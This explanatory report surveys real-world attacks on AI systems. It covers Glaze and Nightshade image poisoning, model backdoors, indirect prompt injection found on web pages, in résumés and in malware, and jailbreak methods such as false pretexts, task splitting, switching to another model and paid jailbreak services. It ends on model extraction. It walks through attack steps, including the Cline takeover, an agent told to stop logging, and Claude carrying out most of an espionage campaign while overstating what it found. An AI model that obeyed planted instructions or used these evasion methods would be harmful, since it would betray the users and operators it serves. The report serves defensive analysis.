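Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning to imitate an artist's style. Nightshade is meant to damage a model that trains on the picture without permission, so it is poisoning in the academic sense. Both programs solve roughly the same problem:

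minimise D(F(*x* + δ), F(*t*)), while keeping δ too small for a person to notice much

Here *x* is the artist's picture, δ is the change to its pixels, and *t* is the target picture. F is the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content and style, and D measures the distance between two such lists. For Nightshade, if *x* shows a dog, *t* might show a cat. The program uses derivatives to adjust the pixels until F's list for the dog is close to its list for the cat. A person still sees a dog and the caption is still "dog", so a model that trains on enough of these pictures begins to draw cats when somebody asks for dogs. For Glaze, *t* is the same picture in another artist's style.

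Glaze and Nightshade use gradient-based attacks, although the artist only chooses a strength and waits for the program to finish. The programs calculate with a model whose parameters are public and rely on the result transferring to other models. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, by which time Glaze had about 2.2 million. So hundreds of thousands of people may have used gradients against AI models without knowing what a gradient is. It is still fair to say that the criminals in the case studies don't compute gradients, but Glaze and Nightshade show that unskilled people can use such attacks once someone has written a convenient program.

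There is no good evidence that the programs have harmed a deployed model. In the Chicago team's own experiments, fewer than 100 Nightshade pictures were enough to corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open image generator. Nobody knows how many altered pictures artists have posted or how many entered a company's training data. No major developer has publicly reported damage, though one that found some would have little reason to announce it.

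Other researchers doubt that the protection lasts. In 2024, Robert Hönig, Florian Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that simple processing, such as enlarging a picture with ordinary software, could undo much of the protection from Glaze and similar programs. In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade pictures with more than 99 per cent accuracy and could remove much of the change. Developers can also try new cleaning methods at any time on pictures they have already copied, which artists can no longer update. The Chicago team has never claimed that its programs protect pictures permanently. Its stated aim for Nightshade is to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to use.

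### Has anyone found a backdoor in a deployed model?

No public report confirms that a criminal or a government has hidden a trigger in the weights of a widely used model. None of the 13 incidents MITRE has added to ATLAS since 2023 is such a case. The closest cases in ATLAS are two older ones, Tay and the altered ransomware samples, which involved corrupted examples but no hidden trigger.

A finding about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 looks more like a backdoor. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote code with serious flaws in about 19 per cent of ordinary tests. When testers said the code was for a customer in Tibet, this rose to about 27 per cent. A backdoor trigger could have a similar effect, but CrowdStrike thought a deliberate backdoor was unlikely. It suggested that the model had learned the association as a side effect of training to follow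 Chinese political rules. Tests like these can't easily establish whether anyone intended the behaviour.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no backdoors exist, because a good backdoor doesn't change a model's behavior in tests that omit the trigger. But criminals have reasons to choose other methods. The thief who compromised LiteLLM in October was testing stolen accounts within hours. Someone who plants documents in training data must wait months for a model that may never be trained on them, and then needs a way to profit from the trigger. A government that wanted long-term access to other countries' software might accept the delay, and its backdoor would be much harder to discover than a malicious package that thousands of people install in an afternoon.

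## Are attackers planting instructions for AI systems to read?

Yes, researchers have found planted instructions on thousands of web pages and in emails, documents and software. But website owners wrote much of this text to confuse or repel AI crawlers, and very few published cases show that planted instructions caused a loss. In MITRE's catalogue, indirect prompt injection is common among the exercises but rare among the incidents.

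### How hidden text becomes an instruction

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise an onion soup recipe on a website. The cook who runs the site has added a sentence, in white text on a white background, asking any AI system that reads the page to mention penguins.

1. The assistant's software downloads the page. To save space, it may discard the layout and colours and keep only the words, so the white sentence now looks the same as the recipe.
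2. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one long input.
3. The model writes a reply based on the whole input. Developers train models to give less weight to web pages than to users, but this does not always work.
4. If the model follows the cook's sentence, the user gets a summary of a soup recipe with a remark about penguins.

A harmful instruction would reach the model the same way. It could do damage only if the right agent visited the page, the text survived the conversion, the model followed the instruction, and the software allowed the action.

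### Attacks and articles about attacks

In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Google first searched for well-known wording, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because security researchers quote the same wording when they explain the attack. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, for example, opens by telling AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses. A simple search for text addressed to AI systems could count that warning as an attack.

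Google therefore used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage as fitting the page's subject or out of place, and people then checked the results. Google did not publish how many passages remained.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases, and added results from the scanning services Censys and Shodan. They found 31,206 matches and kept 15,387 after checking. They describe the total as a minimum, because their phrases would miss most instructions in other languages, in images or in disguised wording. The search would also miss any site that showed its hidden text only to AI agents and sent Common Crawl an ordinary page.

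### Who writes the instructions

In the Common Crawl data alone, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million, or about one in 87,000. A user who visits ordinary websites would seldom come across one, although the researchers call the practice widespread. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an injection.

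The site's own operator had supplied about 81 per cent of the Common Crawl injections. The commonest wording in the whole collection, with 3,504 uses, asks for a list of random numbers. The apparent aims, counted across all three data sources, were:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the AI system's output with nonsense | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
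| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Running a destructive command | 157 | 24 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than 15,387. A site might detect AI visitors with a hidden instruction that asks any AI system filling in a form to include a particular word.

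Khodayari and colleagues classify the requests for nonsense as "offensive", although they conclude that the main targets are crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy a site's content. Site owners who try to spoil a scraper's copy of their own pages are defending their material, so readers who take "offensive" to mean criminal will greatly overestimate the amount of crime.

Google found a similar mix of pranks, guidance for summaries, self-promotion and attempts to drive AI systems away. One site tried to send AI readers to a second page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others contained instructions to delete the files on the reader's machine. Google thought most of the authors were individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and saw few signs of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

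### "Actively weaponised" and "low sophistication"

Unit 42 wrote that indirect prompt injection "is being actively weaponized", and so did Sewani in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an article for the security company Forcepoint. Both mean that people have put harmful instructions on live websites. This is compatible with Google's finding of low sophistication, which is about how well those instructions were made. All three could be right even if no AI system had ever obeyed the instructions.

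Unit 42's best example is a scam page that advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, in several languages, meant to make an AI ad checker approve the ad. The author hid the instructions by shrinking some of the text to nothing, moving some off the screen, and encoding some so that it became readable only after the page had loaded. Notes in the code numbered the methods as layers, so the author was probably working through a list.

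This is a real attacker with an obvious motive. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker, and someone who tries 24 versions may not know which of them works.

Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for hiding and wording the instructions. The wording was mostly simple. Social engineering, such as posing as a developer or presenting an instruction as a security update, made up 85.2 per cent of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards. None of the techniques Unit 42 describes requires the attacker to calculate gradients.

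Unit 42 explains that defenders seldom see which payloads work, so it based its severity ratings on what each payload's author wanted. Unit 42 therefore rates a hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database as "critical", above the scam page, which it rates as "high". The comment took a few seconds to write, and it could do damage only if the agent that read it controlled a database and obeyed. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2 per cent of the intents in Unit 42's records, but Google thought the similar commands it had found were unlikely to succeed.

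Sewani found ten sites by searching Forcepoint's telemetry for four phrases. He writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but does not describe any AI system taking one. Several of the ten look like jokes or messages from the site's owner. One comment is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise. Another tells the AI system not to reveal "the flag", the term in hacking contests for the secret players have to find, so the page may be part of a puzzle. A third says the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and suggests a poem about corn instead. Sewani calls the copyright claim false, but it may be true if the site's owner wrote it.

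The most alarming of the ten sites has a hidden comment with a PayPal link and directions for sending $5,000. Unit 42 lists the same site, so the two reports are not independent sightings. The name in the PayPal link, "shiftypumpkin", suggests a joke, but an agent that followed the directions would still send the money.

Sewani also thinks that shared templates suggest organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95 per cent of their cases, but say that their data do not show coordination. One template appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts, which could easily come from the default settings of a single program. Templates can also spread because people copy jokes.

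Google's best-known figure is a 32 per cent rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33. The rise is some evidence of growing interest, because Google repeated the same search on several snapshots, but three months is a short period. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared Google's findings with Forcepoint's and noted that neither team had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

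| Source | Where it looked | What it counted | Evidence that an AI system obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | 22 techniques, 12 cases described | None confirmed against an ad checker |
| Google | Common Crawl, 2 to 3 billion pages a month | A 32% rise in malicious cases, without a total | None reported |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry | 10 sites | None reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts | Only in their own tests |

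### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6 per cent). Commercial models with secret parameters did so in 5 of 800 runs.

Plain text was the riskiest format, at 3.9 per cent overall and 8 per cent for small models. Converting a page to plain text removes the comments, tags and styling that might help a model recognise that somebody had hidden the sentence. Models rarely obeyed when given the raw page, but a quarter of those runs ended in an error, usually because the page was too long. In six runs a model warned about the injection and then followed it anyway.

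These tests only involved summaries, so they can't show how often an agent would make a payment or delete a file. A rate of 1 per cent could still be worth a criminal's time if enough agents visited the page.

Later injections were better suited to agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. According to Rescana, another security company, an agent trying to fix a software error about a missing licence key arrives at a page that tells it to buy one for about $3 by card or 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. The site then produces a fake key. This design is much cleverer than asking for $5,000, because the purchase seems to be part of the job and the user may not notice the small charge.

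Rescana calls this "active exploitation" and says several models were susceptible, including two of Google's Gemini models and two of Meta's Llama models. But those results came from researchers' tests, which don't show that anyone lost money. Payments to an Ethereum wallet are public, so anyone could check whether money had arrived, but not whether an agent or a person had sent it.

### Tools for sale and poisoned tool descriptions

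In July 2026 the email-security company Proofpoint reported that members of closed criminal forums were selling tools for indirect prompt injection. The company thinks attackers are preparing new techniques, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives a starting price of about $150 a month. The advertisements are good evidence that sellers expect demand, but they don't show that the tools work, and sellers on such forums often exaggerate.

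Help Net Security reports that Bitsight found a 67 per cent rise in mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP across 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. The figure combines all three subjects, and people in general, including criminals, were talking more about agents in those months, so the increase for injection alone could be larger or smaller.

More direct evidence comes from the places where developers get tools for their agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study by Ox Security of 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions in the description an agent reads when choosing a tool. Only 16 per cent ran code when a user installed or imported them. For agent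 skills, the figures were 26 per cent and zero.

These are shares of the flagged components, and the number flagged could be small. Ox Security also reports that 44 per cent of them contained instructions to send data out, which some legitimate tools have to do. Even so, the result differs from Koi Security's study of ClawHub, where nearly all of the malicious skills were designed to trick the user. Attackers may have begun to address the agent directly, or the two companies may have been looking for different things.

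None of this work covers social media. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, and Google said it had left injections on social media for a separate study. People can post there without owning a website, so the share of injections that come from attackers could be higher than on the open web.

### Job applicants, academics and marketers

Many of the people who plant instructions are not criminals. Unit 42 lists "hire me" messages in résumés and attempts to influence reviews of academic papers among the low-impact cases known before its study.

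A job applicant can add white text telling an AI screening system to rate him highly. In 2025 the staffing company ManpowerGroup told the *New York Times* that it was finding hidden text in about 10 per cent of the résumés it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, which makes recruitment software, put the share at about 1 per cent. Neither figure shows how common prompt injection is, because hidden text also includes lists of keywords meant for older software that only matches words. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 prompts aimed at AI screeners, on 23 hosts, but most people send their résumés to employers without publishing them. Employers also hide requests in application forms to catch candidates who have an AI agent apply for them.

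In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers by authors from 14 institutions that contained hidden text asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. One author defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules.

The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning later set a similar trap by hiding instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, asking any AI system to include certain phrases in its review. In March 2026 they announced that they had rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors had used AI to review other people's work after agreeing not to. This is unusually good evidence that hidden text can work on commercial chatbots in ordinary use, because the phrases turned up in submitted reviews. The success rate is unknown, since the organisers couldn't count the chatbots that ignored the instruction. It is also easier to get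 a chatbot to include an odd phrase than to give a better verdict, which it may recognise as cheating.

Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies were trying to promote themselves by adding to the notes that some AI assistants keep about their users from one conversation to the next. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already typed in. The request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

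The assistant receives such a prompt as if its user had typed it, so it is harder to tell apart from a real request than text on a web page is. One click could affect answers about health or money long afterwards. However, Microsoft counted links and did not show how many assistants had stored the note. It said it had added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce some of the reported behaviour.

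### Text for AI malware analysers

Security companies use language models to read suspicious programs, so malware authors have started putting instructions for those models in their malware. In June 2025, Check Point described the failed attempt that MITRE catalogues, an unfinished program with instructions for any model reading it to report that it had found no malware.

In December 2025 Koi Security described a similar case in a JavaScript package that imitated a popular code-checking tool. The package contained a sentence telling the reader to forget everything it knew and that the code was legitimate. The program never used this sentence, so it was probably written for an AI scanner. Koi's analysts recognised the package as malicious, but it had been downloaded nearly 19,000 times. Cases like these become public because the trick failed, since nobody would report a file that an AI scanner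 had wrongly cleared.

### Cases with damage

In Clubic's October 2026 article *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille, Check Point's technical director for France, described an injection that worked. He said a company had set AI agents to read its security logs, which record every connection to its systems. Attackers used the headers of their web requests, technical labels that a server copies into its logs, to tell the agent to stop recording traffic from a certain address for ten minutes. The agent did so, and the attackers later sent another message telling it to resume.

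If the account is accurate, the injection itself did the harm by hiding the attackers' activity. But Merveille named no company and provided no documents, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks. The affected company also seems to have made the basic mistake of giving an agent that only had to read logs the power to switch them off.

There is much more public detail about the compromise of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, in February 2026. Its developers had set up an agent running on Claude to sort the problem reports that users filed on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, the agent read the title as part of its instructions, and it was able to run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the agent but failed to cancel one of the tokens it used to publish software. The attack that Khan described had four steps:

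1. The attacker files a report whose title contains an instruction, and the agent obeys by running the attacker's code on a machine that works for the project.
2. The code plants altered files in a store that the project's release process also uses.
3. The release process loads those files, which lets the attacker copy the publishing tokens.
4. The attacker uses a token to publish his own version of Cline.

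On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant, on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish a password stealer.

The injection was only the first step, which let a stranger run code on the project's machine. The rest was an ordinary theft of credentials that Cline could have stopped by cancelling the token. Khan had tested his method on a copy of the project, and he believes someone else found the test and used the method on the real project. The claim that the thief got in by injection therefore depends largely on Khan's account, but the malicious release itself is beyond doubt.

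Attackers can also get an agent to run their code without planting instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the security firm Pandex checked 8,565 llms.txt files, which software companies publish to guide AI agents through their documentation. Pandex found 237 references to packages that were missing, misnamed or out of date. It put its own harmless code under such names, and the first agent ran it within four minutes. In tests with an ordinary request to build a project from a company's documentation, two GPT-5 models ran the code at least 90 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 on a medium setting did so 30 per cent of the time.

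The software companies had written these instructions themselves and published them openly, so a filter for hidden or hostile text would not have flagged them. Pandex also found that someone had already used the trick to distribute real malware, and it notified the company whose file pointed to the malware.

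## How do malicious users get past a model's refusals?

The methods that AI companies describe in their threat reports are mostly ordinary deception. Users invent a respectable reason for a request, split a task into pieces that look harmless, ask again in milder words, or take the request to another model. The user is the attacker here, unlike in indirect prompt injection, where the user is often the victim.

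### Why a jailbreak counts as an attack on the product

A user who gets past a model's refusal attacks the product as well as his eventual victim, as when a fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write to pensioners. This is true even if he pays for a subscription, which entitles him to use the model but not to remove its limits. If the model had helped him without refusing, he would have misused the product without attacking its safeguards, and the provider would have had a gap in those safeguards to fix.

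In February 2026, Google (2026) wrote that it had not observed "direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products" from advanced persistent threat actors, the industry's term for skilled groups that usually work for a state. Three months earlier, it had described users linked to China and Iran who lied to its Gemini model to get help that the model would normally refuse. The two statements are probably compatible only if Google doesn't count this kind of lie as a "direct attack".

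Providers usually train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate programs that look for forbidden content and block it), and have staff who investigate suspicious accounts. A user who gets past one of these safeguards may still run into another.

### False pretexts

In one case from late 2025, a China-linked user asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system he had already broken into. Gemini refused. According to Google, he then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers attack practice systems for points, and Gemini gave him information he could use against the real system. He used the same excuse for weeks, including in requests for help with phishing. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* adds that an Iranian group, MUDDYCOAST, posed as university students. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes Google as saying that it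 took further action to stop the China-linked user.

Malicious users can get past refusals by lying about who they are, because honest people ask the same questions. A student in a security contest and a thief may both need to know how to exploit a flaw, and the model can't check which one is typing. If it refused both, it would be much less useful for teaching and defence.

A user can also tell the model to play a role that suits the request. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May by its threat-intelligence group, calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking" and describes a group called UNC2814 telling the model to act as a security expert. The role can also be close to the truth. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases from the previous eight months, describes a Chinese contractor who told Claude to act as a public-opinion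 analyst serving the Chinese government. Claude produced the briefings on dissidents that he wanted.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how a group can combine a false pretext with a divided task. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which worked roughly as follows:

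1. A person entered a target, such as a technology company, a bank or a government agency.
2. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing.
3. The system divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as listing the services on a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself.
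4. The system stored the results between sessions and used them to choose the next jobs.
5. People reviewed the findings at a few points, for example before Claude exploited a flaw or before the group decided which data to keep.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The group relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools. Claude made the work harder by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work and secrets that turned out to be public.

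Anthropic calls the role-play "the key", but it also says that the individual jobs ran without the wider malicious context. It is hard to tell how much of that context was hidden, because Anthropic also writes that Claude itself split the attacks into jobs for other copies and kept written records of the whole operation. Some copies must therefore have seen a good deal of the attack, and for them the story about defensive testing probably mattered more than the division of the work.

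Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its persistence, and spent the next ten days investigating its extent, closing accounts and warning victims. Anthropic's report omits the prompts, the victims' names and the reasons for blaming the Chinese state, so outsiders can check little of it.

### Splitting the work

An Iranian malware developer tried both open and disguised requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, according to Anthropic. He had more success when he divided his projects into ordinary web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. The results included fake login windows and a page that sent him stolen passwords.

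A group in northern Yemen used the same method to write guidance software for rockets. Its members concealed what the software was for and divided the work among sessions so that no single session showed the whole project. They also had separate copies of Claude work as programmer, researcher and reviewer. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

Sometimes each request is innocent on its own. A Russian buyer of goods with military uses asked Claude for price enquiries, supplier lists and tender documents, which any purchasing department might need. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played the people users met. Its instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and the fraud was not visible in any single conversation.

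A safeguard that examines only one message or session will tend to miss such projects, because their purpose becomes clear only when the provider connects many sessions, and often many accounts. But connecting thousands of harmless-looking requests may also cast suspicion on people doing honest work.

### Asking again in milder words

Users who meet a refusal often don't need a new method. Several of those in Anthropic's September report simply negotiated:

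| User | What Claude objected to | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Political criteria for scoring the work of radio staff | Gave the criteria neutral names and kept scoring |
| The same coordinator | Naming real people as militants | Attributed the material to anonymous sources |
| Turkish firm selling an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia | A dossier that amounted to political defamation | Agreed on milder wording and continued the project |
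| Student at a Chinese police academy | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Asked again and got advice on controlling ten named citizens |

The student's case is the most serious, because the later answer included measures such as intercepting people before they could file complaints and summoning them for coercive interviews. Anthropic does not describe how he changed the request. It admits that in a related case Claude had helped over many sessions without intervention, so the user in that case had no refusal to get past.

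### Switching to another model

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that supplied AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

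Anthropic closed the accounts, but the developer returned within days. He then added an automatic test that failed if a forbidden biology question reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer described the work as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same research could help produce a vaccine. The case is still good evidence of deliberate evasion, since the developer built and tested software for that purpose.

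Some users choose a weaker model from the same company. A researcher outside the United States who was working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, older or smaller models with less strict safeguards. Anthropic thinks its classifiers kept him away from its better models and that the help he got was mainly clerical. Anthropic is judging its own defences here, but its account is plausible because neither model could do expert-level biology. In another case, employees of the Chinese company Zhipu were trying to copy the hacking abilities of American models. They gave up on Anthropic's Fable and moved to two models whose safeguards they considered weaker.

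Using several models isn't by itself evidence that a user is evading refusals. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), found a growing number of users who did so, but its example is a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators. The operation may have chosen ChatGPT just because it wrote better prompts. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a China-linked espionage group that used one tool to send work to Claude, Gemini or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but does not attribute this to refusals. The evidence is stronger in the chikungunya case, because Anthropic had the code that sent refused requests elsewhere.

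### Models without refusals

A user can avoid refusals altogether by running an open-weight model that somebody has altered to remove them. Honeypots have recorded attempts to download such models, but Anthropic's September report does not attribute their use to any named group.

The report does include groups that ran their own models. A consultant used Claude to design a telephone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so closing his account stopped the design work but didn't affect the system. A Chinese researcher building software for attacking air defences connected it to a model on his internal network. Anthropic doesn't say whether either of them had removed a model's refusals, and it probably wouldn't know.

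### From public forums to paid services

People have shared jailbreaks since soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on websites, Reddit and Discord between December 2022 and December 2023. When they tested the prompts on questions that the models were supposed to refuse, the five most effective succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of these had been online for more than 240 days. The users of 28 accounts had kept improving their prompts over more than 100 days. The collection shows that jailbreaks were easy to find, but many of the people who posted them were probably hobbyists, and it doesn't show how many criminals used them.

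Those success rates are out of date, because providers have since changed both their models and the filters around them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers that check what goes into a model and what comes out. The classifiers cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic was testing its own defence against attempts it had generated itself, so determined outsiders could succeed more often. The test covered questions about dangerous weapons, and classifiers limited to that subject do not block requests for propaganda or a fake login page.

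Criminals can also pay someone else to get past the refusals. Google reports that sellers on illicit marketplaces advertise a service called Xanthorox as an independent model, but that it actually relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers don't need to know how to write a jailbreak, and the seller can replace one that stops working. The provider of the real model sees the seller's account and may never learn who the customers are. Storm-2139, the group that Microsoft took to court, ran a similar service for images using stolen keys.

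An advertisement for a jailbroken model is weak evidence of what the buyer gets. Anthropic reports that a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' questions to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

The price of legitimate access may hinder malicious users as much as refusals do. Help Net Security quotes Google's view that the cost of the best models and computing power is one of the main barriers they face. That would explain why the same market sells both stolen keys and jailbreaks.

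### Has anyone used a calculated jailbreak?

Researchers can use gradients to calculate strings that stop a model from refusing, and these strings often look like gibberish. Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign doesn't describe a real adversary using such a string. Neither does the text of its September 2026 report, even though it covers hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of models. Both reports come from one company, so they don't show what OpenAI, Google or Microsoft have found.

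In the nearest case in the September report, an AI company that Anthropic does not name sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic doesn't say who or what wrote the variations, though with so many, they probably weren't all written by hand. The search was systematic and needed only Claude's answers, not derivatives. Its target was Claude's reasoning, whereas most jailbreaks are meant to obtain forbidden help.

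Malicious users have little reason to calculate a string that gets past a model's refusals. Anyone with the parameters needed for the calculation could remove the refusals directly. A string calculated on an open model might also work on a closed one, but lying about a hacking contest takes almost no effort, and the user can change the lie as soon as it fails.

A provider could also miss some automated jailbreaks. An investigator reading a conversation would notice a block of gibberish, but researchers have also used one language model to reword requests to another until the second agrees. The final request can read as if a person wrote it, so an investigator who finds a persuasive story about a security test can't easily tell whether a program produced it.

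### What providers can and cannot see

Providers write about the users they caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is large, but it can't include anyone whose false story the company believed. In the company's logs, a successful lie looks like a helpful conversation with a student or a security tester. Some of the banned accounts may also belong to real testers. The published cases don't show which method is most common, since Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones for its September report and that they are not typical.

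Resellers hide their users. One account in that report, opened with a random email address, passed on messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one of those customers had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. The chikungunya platform also used a service that does not keep the content of conversations. Someone using a stolen key appears in the logs as the key's owner, and a French-speaking hacktivist rotated through several stolen keys to mix his traffic with the real customers' traffic.

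Companies sometimes fill gaps in what they know by sharing information. A tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to an operation writing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Users also occasionally reveal what they did with the model's answers. Anthropic knows that the group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

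## Are rivals copying models through their public interfaces?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all say that rivals are collecting answers from American language models to train their own. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, including more than 150 million exchanges it attributes to a single company, but outsiders can check very little of its account. The method also differs from what researchers first meant by model extraction.

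### Working out a model from its answers

In the academic version, the attacker chooses queries whose answers reveal the model's parameters or its decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get another. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to models on commercial services run by Amazon and BigML. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability *p*. Rearranging the formula gives:

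ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w* · *x* + *b*

The attacker chose *x* and the service returned *p*, so only the weights *w* and the constant *b* are unknown. Each query gives one equation. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to copy it.

Nobody has publicly copied a whole modern language model this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer. Before it chooses the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It computes the list of scores, *z*, by multiplying an internal list of numbers, *h*, by a large matrix, *W*:

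*z* = *W* *h*

The vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens while *h* has only 2,000 numbers. The lists of scores can vary in at most 2,000 independent ways, whatever prompts the attacker sends. By collecting more than 2,000 lists and checking how many are independent, he learns the length of *h* and can also reconstruct *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI's interface did not return all the scores, but users could raise the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the top few, which was enough to work out the rest. Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. This was an exercise done with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make it harder.

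A single layer is no use as a chatbot, and a rival who wants a working one has an easier method.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's answers, does not require the stronger model's scores or parameters. The developer calculates gradients only for its own model, as in any training. Distillation is an ordinary technique that companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

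The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, the long text it writes while working out a reply. Providers usually hide this text and show a summary, so rivals try to get the model to reveal it. In February 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. The prompts told Gemini that the language of its "thinking content" had to match the user's language. Google thinks the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the hidden text. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, but did not name any.

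In the same report, Google said it had seen no direct attacks by state-backed groups, but that statement covers only 2025. The accusations against Chinese companies don't contradict it, because a company that copies a rival's product is not a state hacking group, even if its government knows about the copying.

### The campaigns against Claude

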